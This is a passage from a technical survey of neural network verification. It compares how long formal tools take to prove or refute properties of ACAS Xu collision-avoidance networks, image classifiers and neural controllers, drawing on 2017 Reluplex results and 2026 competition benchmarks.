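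Even this test doesn't fully isolate the effect of region size. A larger region contains all the old points and some new ones, so the margin can only shrink or stay the same. The same experiment offers slight evidence that the margin matters too. At δ = 0.025, three inputs that stayed robust at every radius tested took 53, 57 and 221 seconds, while a fourth, for which Reluplex found a counterexample at δ = 0.05, took 609 seconds.

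The size of the input region may explain some of the differences between the ten properties. Property 1 allows every direction and heading, while properties 3 and 4 restrict the angles to narrow ranges or a single value. A wider region usually leaves more neurons unstable, which would explain the extra splits. This is an inference, because the published tables include the number of splits but not the number of unstable neurons.

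However, volume alone is a poor predictor of verification time. If we take the ranges in property 7 as the whole input space, property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of it and property 9 about one part in 32 million. Yet property 9 took about 150 times as long to verify as property 3 did on average. Its four separate cases might account for a factor of four. The rest would have to come from other features, such as the margin, the shape of the region or the weights of N3,3, the only network Katz and colleagues checked for property 9.

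They attributed the timeout on property 7 to its large input domain and to the particular network. They could not know at the time that the property was false.

### The same properties in 2026

At VNN-COMP 2026, tools had to check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. This made 186 instances, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. (Other benchmarks at the competition used the same networks for relational properties, which a later section covers.)

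α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186 instances, verifying 139 and falsifying 47. NeuralSAT and nnenum also verified all 139 but found counterexamples for only 44 of the other 47, and nnenum gave one wrong answer. SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits, solved 92, verifying 54 and falsifying 38.

Ladner and colleagues list each tool's time on every instance by number, without naming the property. The numbers appear to cover properties 1 to 4 in groups of 45, followed by one instance each for properties 5 to 10. The answers support this reading, because the only false instances in the third and fourth groups are the seventh, eighth and ninth, which match the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out when they checked properties 3 and 4. Those networks are used when the previous advisory was COC and at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation.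 COC may well be the right advice there, so a counterexample is not necessarily a fault in the network.

With this matching, all 54 of SuperSimple's proofs are for properties 3 and 4, the two for which Reluplex needed the fewest splits on average. Its single pass of linear bounds wasn't enough to prove any of the 45 true instances of property 1, or any of properties 5, 6, 9 and 10.

The next table compares average times for the properties that Reluplex proved on more than one network, or on the only network tested. The 2026 averages cover only the true instances.

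| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | nnenum, 2026 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 hours | 10.9 s | 1.6 s |
| 3 | 11 minutes | 0.4 s | 1.2 s |
| 4 | 5 minutes | 0.2 s | 1.1 s |
| 5 | 5.4 hours | 7.1 s | 3.2 s |
| 6 | 50 hours | 36.4 s | 10.3 s |
| 9 | 28 hours | 20.0 s | 2.1 s |
| 10 | 5.5 hours | 2.6 s | 1.6 s |

The times have fallen by a factor of hundreds or thousands, but many of the differences between properties remain. For nnenum, property 6 still takes the longest, followed by property 9, and properties 3 and 4 take the least. The differences are smaller for PyRAT, which needed at least 0.8 seconds even for the easiest proofs.

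On one network, N3,3, nnenum proved property 4 in 0.1 seconds, property 3 in 0.4, property 1 in 4, property 9 in 20 and property 2 in 67. Because the network is the same in each case, its weights can't explain why property 9 is so much harder than property 3.

The gap between properties 1 and 2 is even more informative because they share an input region. On N3,3, they also start with the same unstable neurons and differ only in the output condition. Both properties hold on six of the 45 networks, and on each of these nnenum took between 2 and 17 times as long for property 2. A small margin is a plausible reason, since property 2 is false on the other 39 networks and may only just hold on these six. Its form may also contribute, since the advisory that scores higher than COC can differ across the region.

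The weights still affect verification time. Property 1 has the same input region and output condition for all 45 networks, but nnenum's times ranged from 1 to 78 seconds.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked property 2 on 36 networks and reported one proof and 35 counterexamples, but the 2026 competition results for the same networks contain two proofs and 34 counterexamples. At least five tools proved the property for each of the two networks, and no tool produced a valid counterexample for either. Rounding in Reluplex's floating-point arithmetic or a small difference in how the competition's files state the property might explain the one mismatch.

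### What changed between 2017 and 2026

Tools now usually begin with an attack, so finding counterexamples no longer depends on the search that produces proofs. α,β-CROWN refuted property 7 in 0.37 seconds, after Reluplex had timed out on it, and property 8 in 0.32 seconds, compared with 11 hours for Reluplex. Property 7 is still hard to attack. SuperSimple, NeuralSAT and several other tools found no counterexample to it, perhaps because the violations occupy a small part of a very large region.

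Input splitting is one important change in how verifiers find proofs. Reluplex split only on neurons, and each split directly settled the state of one ReLU. Splitting an input's range narrows the possible values of many neurons at once, and some of them become stable. This suits networks with only five inputs. PyRAT splits on inputs for small networks like these. CORA, which solved 184 of the 186 instances, splits on both inputs and neurons.

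Bounds have also improved. Reluplex tightened the bounds on individual neurons using the equations in its simplex calculation, and splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. Newer tools carry linear bounds or other geometric descriptions through the whole network.

Most of the 2026 entries also ran on machines with graphics processors. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, lists the α,β-CROWN developers' settings for ACAS Xu. With these settings, the verifier processes 1,000 pieces at a time, skips the initial attempt to prove the property without splitting, and uses ordinary CROWN bounds instead of training the slopes. For these networks, computing quick bounds on many small pieces seems to be faster than spending longer on each one.

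But graphics processors can't be the whole explanation. nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card. It passes sets of possible values through the network, splits a set when it meets an unstable neuron, and uses approximations that need less computation where they are good enough. It proved all 139 true instances this way, each in at most 78 seconds.

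## Image classifiers: how the perturbation sets the cost

The ACAS Xu properties differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why one takes longer to verify than another. Local robustness is easier to study, because a single number, the radius, sets the size of the region. For an image x with correct class c and a radius ε, the specification is:

f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other class j and every valid image x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for all i.

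Here f_j is the network's score for class j, and i indexes the pixel values. An image is valid if its pixel values are within the normal range, such as 0 to 1. Researchers often write the radius as a fraction of 255, because image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A radius of 2/255 lets every value change by up to two of those steps, which a person would hardly notice.

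### Why middle radii take the longest

A specification that fails at one radius also fails at every larger one, so each image has a critical radius, the distance to the nearest image that the network misclassifies. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call this distance the minimum adversarial distortion.

The specification "h(x) + 0.1x is at most 1.2 for all x between −ε and ε" uses the two-neuron network h from the first section. For any ε of at least 0.5, the true maximum of h(x) + 0.1x is 1 + 0.1ε, so the specification holds up to the critical radius of 2 and fails beyond it.

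| Radius ε | True maximum | Best linear upper bound | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.94 | one pass of bounds (both neurons are stable) |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.175 | one pass of bounds |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 1.38 | bounds and one split |
| 1.9 | 1.19 | 1.57 | bounds and one split |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | – | a counterexample, x = 2.5 |

From the second row to the third, the margin shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05 while the bound's error grows from 0.075 to 0.23. One pass of bounds is enough up to a radius of about 1.06, and a gradient search from x = 0 finds a violation at any radius above 2. Only the radii in between need splitting. One split is enough for this network, but a real image classifier may need thousands.

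In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026), researchers varied only the radius for each pair of image and network. They first tried 20 radii between 0.001 and 0.4. They then moved in steps of 0.002, upwards from the largest radius at which the property held and downwards from the smallest at which it failed, until a query reached its one-hour limit. They report many timeouts, particularly where the answers change from UNSAT to SAT. Some of that clustering results from the search method, since each stepwise search continued until a query timed out. Even so, an hour was often too little to settle the radii between the largest proven one and the smallest with a counterexample.

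Attacks also become less reliable near the critical radius. Tjeng and colleagues could measure this because their verifier gave exact answers for several handwritten-digit classifiers. They ran a gradient attack from one random starting point per image, and its success rate fell sharply as the critical radius approached the radius of the attack. If the nearest misclassified image is barely inside the region, few starting points lead to it. For a network trained to resist perturbations of 0.4, the attack found counterexamples for 39% of the test images, but 49% had one.

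### Unstable neurons and running time

Tjeng and colleagues turned verification into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output y, they add a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and require:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal z. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the four conditions would give the relaxation from the first section. Because a must be either 0 or 1, the solver has to search over the states of the unstable neurons, but stable neurons add nothing to the search.

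To show how much a small region helps, Tjeng and colleagues computed the limits l and u as if the input could be any image, and imposed the radius only afterwards. For the same network and specification, the average time to solve the program, excluding the time to compute the limits, rose from 0.08 seconds to 56 seconds.

They also compared different networks on the digit images at a radius of 0.1:

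| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (average) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | bounds, linear programming | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | bounds, linear programming | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Two hidden layers | attacks | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer | bounds, semidefinite programming | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

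Training on attacks means showing the network perturbed images that fool it, while training on bounds means minimising an upper limit on its worst-case error. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took 39 times as long to verify as the other.

Tjeng and colleagues conclude that time depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the total. Across the 11 combinations of network and radius for which they give both counts, the rank correlation with average time is about 0.67 for unstable ReLUs and 0.25 for all ReLUs. (A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings agree completely.)

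The number of rival classes left to check also affects verification time. One network for small colour photographs had 107,496 ReLUs, of which 1,906 were unstable on average, yet verification took only 15 seconds per image. Quick bounds ruled out about seven of the ten classes before the main search began, but they ruled out none for the network with one hidden layer, which took 312 seconds to verify.

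Tjeng and colleagues also varied the radius and found that the number of unstable neurons rose with it. In the small convolutional network trained on bounds for a radius of 0.1, the number jumped just beyond 0.102, so training had kept the neurons stable only slightly past the training radius.

### Image benchmarks in the 2026 competition

The next table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, on four image benchmarks at VNN-COMP 2026.

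| Benchmark | Parameters | Values that can change | Instances | Verified | Falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | all 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | all 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | all, about 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |

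The largest network has the best result, but the benchmarks also differ in their regions, architectures, time limits and selection of images, so the table alone doesn't show why.

VGGNet16 allows a cleaner comparison because all 18 instances use the same network. According to the times that Ladner and colleagues list, α,β-CROWN proved 15 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each and the other three in 1,051 to 1,103 seconds each. Changing only the specification therefore made verification up to 120 times slower. The three slow instances come last in the list, which suggests that it runs from the fewest pixels allowed to vary to the most. If only one pixel can vary, most neurons in the early layers receive fixed inputs and the rest vary within narrow ranges, so few are likely to be unstable.

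The network's size still matters on this benchmark. Only four tools solved any instance, while nnenum, NNV and n2v entered but solved none. A tool can benefit from a small perturbation region only if it can pass bounds through all 138 million parameters. The three slow proofs also came close to the time limit, which averaged 20 minutes.

The CIFAR-100 networks sort small colour photographs into 100 classes, so each proof has to rule out 99 other classes. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed the benchmark, left out images that plain CROWN could already verify. Not surprisingly, SuperSimple, which never splits, proved nothing, but it found as many counterexamples as the winner. The TinyImageNet benchmark, with 200 classes and 3.6 million parameters, has a similar design and gave similar results. α,β-CROWN usually found a counterexample there in a little over a second, while most of its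 proofs took between 20 seconds and a minute.

#### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to set how much each patch influences the others. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and it uses softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into proportions. Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes the function exactly linear on each side, but no finite number of splits can make a smooth curve exactly linear. The two networks in the benchmark are very small for transformers, with two or three layers each. Even at a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances unsolved within their 100-second limits.

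Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 properties hold, taking about a second for each, and came first on this benchmark. Nobody has contradicted these results, but the competition did not require a proof. The benchmark's creators had removed every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "verified" would probably have done just as well. They warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

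ACT's result here calls for caution because, on the distribution-shift benchmark described below, it found one of the eight counterexamples and received seven penalties. It may have declared the other seven false properties true, though invalid counterexamples also lead to penalties. The 123 proofs from α,β-CROWN are therefore a safer estimate of what tools can currently verify.

#### Binarised traffic-sign networks

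Erascu and Postovan of the West University of Timisoara proposed a benchmark of three networks that recognise German road signs. The networks are binarised, meaning that their weights, activations or both are restricted to −1 and 1 to save memory and energy. For each network, the benchmark has three images and five perturbation radii, presumably on the scale from 0 to 255.

Ladner and colleagues number the 45 instances but don't give their radii. If the list goes through the images one at a time, with the radii for each image in increasing order, the winner's results are as follows.

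| Radius | Falsified (of 9) | Unsolved | Time per counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 316 s |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.8 to 246 s |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 0.8 to 4.0 s |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.8 to 2.7 s |
| 15 | 9 | 0 | 0.8 to 2.3 s |

The times support this reading. For every image, the time to find a counterexample falls or stays the same as the presumed radius grows.

No tool proved any of the 45 properties, even at the smallest radius. One likely reason is the sign function, which outputs −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If the input of an unstable ReLU ranges from −δ to δ, the upper line is at most δ/2 above the true output, so the error shrinks with the region. The output of an unstable sign neuron can still jump by 2 however small δ is, so a smaller radius helps only if it makes the neuron stable. The sign function is also flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient is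 little use to a gradient attack.

Binarised networks can be easier to verify than this. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) reports exact verification with a solver that learns logical clauses as it works. On a given network, verification slowed as the perturbation radius grew, but at a fixed radius it was faster on networks trained to withstand larger perturbations.

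### The effect of width and training

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University tested how verification time depends on width and training. He trained six convolutional networks to minimise a loss that includes bounds on the worst-case error. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each.

| Images and radius | Network | Correct without perturbation | Verified as robust | Timeouts |
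|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At a radius of 2/255, the wider CIFAR-10 network had more than twice as many timeouts as the narrower one on the same images, so size can matter when the specification stays the same. At 8/255, the extra width made no difference.

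The larger radius had far fewer timeouts. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a larger radius makes more neurons unstable, because Kaulen trained a separate pair of networks for each radius. The pair trained for 8/255 had to withstand much larger perturbations and lost about 27 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. The lower accuracy explains only part of the drop in timeouts, by producing more misclassified images, which are their own counterexamples and need no proof. Timeouts also fall as a share of correctly classified images, from about 8% to 2% for the standard network and from 17% to 2% for the wide one.

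The timeouts also leave it unclear which network is more robust at 2/255. The standard network has more verified images, but if every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would lead by 74.6% to 72.6%.

For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of these instances, including 18 that had timed out. The winner proved 27 and refuted 11 within time limits that averaged six minutes.

Changing a network after training can also make it easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues took the slowest network in their comparison, which had 500 ReLUs, and set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of its second-layer weights to zero. The average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of timeouts from 16% to 3%, while the error rate on unperturbed digits rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. ReluSplitter, which a later section covers, makes a network harder to verify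 by destabilising neurons without changing the network's function.

### Other ways to describe the region

Letting every pixel vary by the same small amount is convenient, but it poorly describes how real photographs change. Specifying a different kind of perturbation changes both what a proof means and how hard it is to find.

A specification can limit how many pixels change. In the VGGNet16 benchmark, the specification fixes which pixels may change. *FocusBranch* (2026) covers a harder version, in which any pixels may change, up to a given number. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 80 million sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. *FocusBranch* reports proofs for 99.8% of the candidate instances with three pixels, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five. The researchers tested two of their networks, including by far the largest, only with three pixels because the bounds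 were already loose there. These two networks therefore can't explain the drop at four and five pixels.

A physical change in the scene can alter every pixel yet depend on a single number. The MetaRoom benchmark covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of a tiny fraction of a degree. It simulates each movement, records the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and gives the verifier a box with those limits. The box includes every view along the camera's path, but also a vast number of images that no camera movement could produce. The extra images do little harm when the movements are this small, and α,β-CROWN verified 93 of the 100 instances and falsified 6.

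#### Generators

Another option is to make the source of the variation part of the network. In the distribution-shift benchmark, a generative network takes a handwritten digit and a few numbers that describe a slant, and produces a slanted digit, which a classifier then labels. Tools verify the two networks as one. Of the 792 inputs, 784 appear to be the original digit's fixed pixels, leaving eight that can vary. Six tools solved all 72 instances, verifying 64 and falsifying 8. SuperSimple proved 53 of the 64 without splitting.

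The cGAN benchmark has even fewer free inputs but is much harder to verify. Its generator produces a picture of the road with a vehicle at a requested distance from five inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The specification allows the five inputs to vary within small ranges and requires the estimate to stay within a range slightly wider than the range allowed for the requested distance.

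α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each verified 8 of the 21 instances, falsified 12 and left one unsolved, with an average limit of 17 minutes. NNV, CORA and n2v found counterexamples but no proofs. The benchmark includes transformers and networks of up to 68 million parameters, and the narrow output range may leave little margin. Having few free inputs makes it practical to split on them, but doesn't guarantee that the bounds on each piece will be tight enough.

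SobolBox, which relies on sampling, received credit for verifying nine instances, including one that no other tool solved. It was wrong on two others, so its answer on the instance that only it solved is weak evidence that the property holds.

These proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce, and a real slanted digit may look different from all of them. In the cGAN benchmark, the second network is also used to check the result, so a proof shows that the two networks' distances match, but both distances could be wrong for the vehicle's position in the picture.

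#### Neural activation patterns

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, object that we learn almost nothing about untested images by verifying a small box around a known one. They instead define the region by a neural activation pattern, which assigns each ReLU a 1 if its output must be positive, a 0 if its output must be zero, or a star if either is allowed. The region contains all inputs that match the pattern, and the specification requires the network to put them all in the same class.

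In the network h, the pattern (1, 0) means that the left-hand ReLU is active and the right-hand one is inactive, which happens when −0.5 < x ≤ 0.5. Suppose we want to prove that h is positive. This is true for (1, 0) and for (1, *), which covers every x above −0.5. It is false for (*, *), which covers all inputs, because h is zero below −0.5. So (1, *) is a minimal pattern, since replacing its 1 with a star would make the property false.

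The verifier doesn't need to split on a neuron whose state is fixed, because one side of the split is already chosen. Each star makes the region larger or leaves it unchanged, but may leave the verifier with one more unstable neuron. In 2023, Geng and colleagues derived patterns from the neuron states shared by examples of a class, but these patterns fixed many neurons that the proof did not need. The 2024 method starts with such a pattern and replaces one state at a time with a star, keeping each change if the verifier Marabou can still prove the property. This takes many verification runs, so Geng and colleagues also developed faster versions based on random sampling and adversarial examples.

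An ACAS Xu network illustrates the effect for head-on encounters where the correct advisory is "weak left". Each percentage is the share of the "weak left" region that a specification covers.

| Specification | Share covered |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three reference points | 4.23% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three points | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
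| The same pattern with unnecessary states removed | 32.43% |

Even the last pattern covers only a third of the region. For image classifiers, Geng and colleagues estimate that minimal patterns can increase the volume of the verifiable region by several orders of magnitude.

Checking whether a new image belongs to the region takes one run of the network. If the image produces a verified pattern, the network is certain to give it the corresponding label, but that label may be wrong. A photograph of a cat that produces the pattern for dogs would provably get the label "dog". Unlike a radius around a photograph, the region depends on the network, so retraining changes which images the specification covers.

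Geng and colleagues also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a slightly larger relative of VGGNet16, but found it impractical to verify them with current tools.

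## Controllers: properties of a whole state space and of many time steps

Most specifications for image classifiers cover a small region around a known image. A controller, which is a network that repeatedly reads a machine's state and chooses an action, has to work in every state the machine might reach. It also has to keep working over many time steps, because each action leads to a new state where the controller must act again.

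One way to verify a controller is to prove a property of a single step for all states in a large region. Another is to start with a small set of states and follow it through many steps.

### Proving that an energy always falls

A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom because friction takes away its energy. Control engineers use the same idea to prove that a system is stable, meaning it returns to a resting point. They look for a Lyapunov function V that is zero at the resting point, is positive in every other state, and falls at every step. V behaves like energy but needn't have a physical meaning.

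For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, the state x consists of six numbers: two for its position, one for its tilt, and three for how fast these are changing. If π is the controller and f describes how the drone moves, the next state is x⁺ = f(x, π(x)). The property to prove, for every x in a box B, is:

if c₁ < V(x) < c₂, then V(x⁺) < V(x) and x⁺ is still in B.

The states with V between c₁ and c₂ form a ring around the resting point, and the property means the drone always moves inwards from there. Developers often train V as a second network alongside the controller. Training can only make V fall in the states it samples, so a verifier has to check the rest.

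The box is usually large. In one task in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), the drone's six state variables have ranges of ±12, ±13.2, ±12, ±19.2, ±20.4 and ±88.8. Ranges this wide are likely to leave many neurons unstable.

The edges of the ring inside the box depend on V, which is itself a network, so the specification can't describe them with simple limits on the inputs. For each piece of the box, the verifier must show that V is at most c₁, that V is at least c₂, or that the step meets the required conditions. A piece that crosses an edge of the ring may need splitting even if V falls steeply inside the ring.

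The quantity to bound, V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x), also contains x in three places. Loose bounds on the controller's output widen the computed range of next states, which widens the range of V after the step. If the tool doesn't track that both values of V depend on the same x, it compares the highest V after the step with the lowest V before it.

The amount by which V falls at each step shrinks to zero near the resting point. In a system with one state variable, where x⁺ = 0.9x and V(x) = |x|, V falls by 0.1 at x = 1, by 0.001 at x = 0.01, and not at all at x = 0. If a tool uses interval arithmetic on a piece from a to b, with a above zero, it computes that V is at least a before the step and at most 0.9b after it, so the proof works only if 0.9b < a. Covering the range from 0.01 to 1 then takes 44 pieces, and covering 0.0001 to 1 takes 88. No finite number of pieces can cover the range all the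 way down to zero.

Linear bounds would settle this example without splitting, but with a real controller they leave some error, and verification succeeds only if that error is smaller than the shrinking margin. The inner edge c₁ excludes the region around the point where the error cannot be smaller than the margin, but the states in that region then need a separate argument.

### The 275-parameter benchmark

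Splitting the range of each of six inputs into 20 pieces makes 20⁶ boxes, or 64 million. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark has an average limit of 27 seconds per instance, so a tool would have to bound 2.4 million boxes per second to check them all in time. Verifiers split only where the bounds are inconclusive, but in a problem like this that can be most of the region.

LSNC-ReLU is the stability benchmark from the start of the first section. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed it and trained a small ReLU network to imitate the drone's motion, so that the problem doesn't include the sines and cosines of the real equations. Any proof therefore applies to the network, and to the drone only as far as the two agree. Each specification uses a randomly chosen ring.

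α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved every instance, verifying 68 and falsifying 12. NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT eight, but neither proved anything. Ladner and colleagues list no results here for NeuralSAT, n2v or SuperSimple, although the developers of all three entered them for every benchmark on the main track. The results leave out tools that timed out on every instance, so these three probably solved none.

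LinearizeNN is another controller benchmark. Its network has 203,000 parameters and steers an aircraft along a taxiway using generated camera images. Each specification requires the output to stay close to a linear function of the inputs within one part of the state space. Nine tools solved all 60 instances. The network has about 700 times as many parameters as the one in LSNC-ReLU, but only four inputs, and no Lyapunov function determines the region. The time limits were also far longer, averaging 15 minutes.

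### Clipping away what the bounds have already proved

A bound that fails to prove a property on a whole box often still proves it on part of the box. Zhou and colleagues cut off the proven part, a step they call clipping, so that the verifier doesn't have to check it again.

Clipping can prove the specification "h is at most 1.05" from the first section in two passes. In the first pass, with the lower slope α set to 0, the upper bound on h is 0.75x + 0.75. This reaches 1.5 at x = 1, which is too high to prove the specification for the whole range. But the bound is at most 1.05 for every x up to 0.4, so only the range from 0.4 to 1 is left to check. There x + 0.5 is always positive, and a second pass with α = 1 gives an upper bound of exactly 1. Splitting at zero takes three passes, one for the whole range and one for each half.

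With several inputs, the linear bound cuts the box at a slant, so the remaining region is no longer a box. Relaxed clipping replaces that region with the smallest box that contains it. Complete clipping keeps the slanted cut and uses it to tighten the limits on individual neurons.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference between relaxed and complete clipping with a box where x₁ runs from −1 to 2 and x₂ from −2 to 1. Splitting on a neuron leaves only the points where x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. The smallest box around these points has x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 5/7 and 1. In the original box, the input to a neuron that receives x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 could be as high as 22. Relaxed clipping lowers this limit to 2, and complete clipping lowers it to 0, the true maximum.

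For a single cut, complete clipping is exact. Suppose the box has centre m and half-widths εⱼ, and the cut keeps the points with g·x + d ≤ 0. The lowest value of a·x + c over what remains is:

max over β ≥ 0 of (a + βg)·m − Σⱼ |aⱼ + βgⱼ| εⱼ + c + βd.

The number β sets the penalty for breaking the condition. It is the only unknown, however many inputs there are, and its best value is either zero or one of the ratios −aⱼ/gⱼ, so the tool can find it by sorting these ratios, without a linear programming solver. With several cuts, the tool adjusts one value of β at a time, which may leave the limit slightly loose but still valid. On a hard ACAS Xu instance, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with about 2.5 seconds for Gurobi.

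On 40 instances from an earlier Lyapunov benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved every property with or without clipping:

| Method | Subproblems | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142,293,985 | 115 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 92,402,227 | 99 s |
| Relaxed clipping, applied after each split | 66,412,652 | 98 s |
| Complete clipping | 5,334,421 | 84 s |

Complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. The time saving depends on having few neurons to tighten. On one image classifier, tightening every unstable neuron, instead of the 20 most promising in each layer, more than halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the running time.

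The first row also shows how much harder these properties are than those for aircraft collision avoidance. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN needed about 3.6 million subproblems per Lyapunov proof and about 52,000 per ACAS Xu proof. PyRAT proved 15 of the 40 Lyapunov properties in about six seconds each, so the 27-second limit alone can't explain why it proved none in 2026. The newer instances are probably harder for it.

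Zhou and colleagues then tried larger control problems with a limit of three days each. For the drone with the wide ranges given above, they checked a thin ring where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001. The ring has almost no volume, but α,β-CROWN still has to separate it from everything around it. In a grid of 64 million boxes, even a flat slice across the region passes through 3.2 million. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN timed out. With relaxed clipping it finished in 58 hours, after 2.6 billion subproblems, and with complete clipping it finished in 22 hours, after 1.1 billion. For a version of the drone problem with a larger stable region, only the run with complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

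### Safety certificates

A system can be safe without coming to rest, as when a car stays in its lane. To prove this kind of safety, engineers use a certificate function W that marks some states as safe, for instance those where W(x) ≤ 0. They then have to prove two things:

- every state with W(x) ≤ 0 satisfies the safety constraint;
- if W(x) ≤ 0, then W(x⁺) ≤ 0.

The second condition is called forward invariance. Together, the conditions guarantee that a system that starts in a marked state stays safe forever, even though the verifier examines only one step.

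The cersyve benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026 tests whether both conditions hold over the whole bounded state space. It has 12 networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Each network combines the certificate, the controller, the dynamics and the safety constraint. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 instances, verifying six and falsifying six. PyRAT and CORA missed one proof each, and ACT missed three. SuperSimple, which never splits, found all six counterexamples but proved none of the other six instances.

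The benchmark includes a pre-trained certificate for each control task and a fine-tuned version of it. Half of the properties are true and half are false, which suggests that fine-tuning repaired the flawed certificates, but the published results don't match each pre-trained network with its fine-tuned version.

PyRAT proved five of the six true properties in cersyve but none of the 68 in LSNC-ReLU, even though the cersyve networks are larger. Some of the cersyve tasks have only two state variables, and tools had 90 seconds per instance. The second condition requires only that W stay at or below zero, not that it fall at every step, so the margin need not shrink to zero at a resting point.

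### Following a controller through many steps

Finding a Lyapunov function or a safety certificate can be difficult, and neither directly shows that a robot will reach its goal within six seconds. To check a deadline like this, a tool can compute the reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in at a given time. The tool bounds the controller's actions over the set of initial states, computes where the robot could go before the controller acts again, and repeats the process from the resulting set.

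Each of these sets has to contain every state the machine could reach, so it is usually too large, and the excess carries over to the next step. If each step makes the set 5% too wide and nothing counteracts this, after 50 steps the set will be about 11 times as wide as it should be.

The excess can be much worse if the tool doesn't track how the action depends on the state. Suppose x⁺ = x + u and the controller chooses u = −0.5x, so that x halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, a tool that bounds x and u separately computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for x⁺. After ten steps, its range extends to almost 58 on either side of zero, which makes the system look unstable, although x is actually within 0.001 of zero.

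To prevent this, tools describe the state and the action as functions of the same initial state. CROWN-Reach represents the controller with CROWN's linear bounds and the machine's motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with a guaranteed error range. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which are sets described by polynomials in shared variables. Both tools can also split the initial set and follow each piece separately.

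### Four tools on twelve control problems

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of tools for verifying systems that change over time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its category for neural controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. None of the controllers has more than about a thousand neurons.

The table covers 11 of the benchmarks. A time means the tool verified the property, "false" means it found a violation, and a dash means there is no result.

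| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight: stay in a box | 4 | 20 | 9 s | 3 s | – | 66 s |
| The same cart: reach a target (two controllers) | 4 | 10 | 2 s, 5 s | 6 s, 7 s | 0.04 s each | 0.1 s each |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8 s | 11 s | – | 7 s |
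| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4 s | 0.6 s | false | 4 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 s | – | 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | 20 | false | false | – | false |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | false | false | – | false |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5 s | 3 s | unclear | 7 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | – | unknown |
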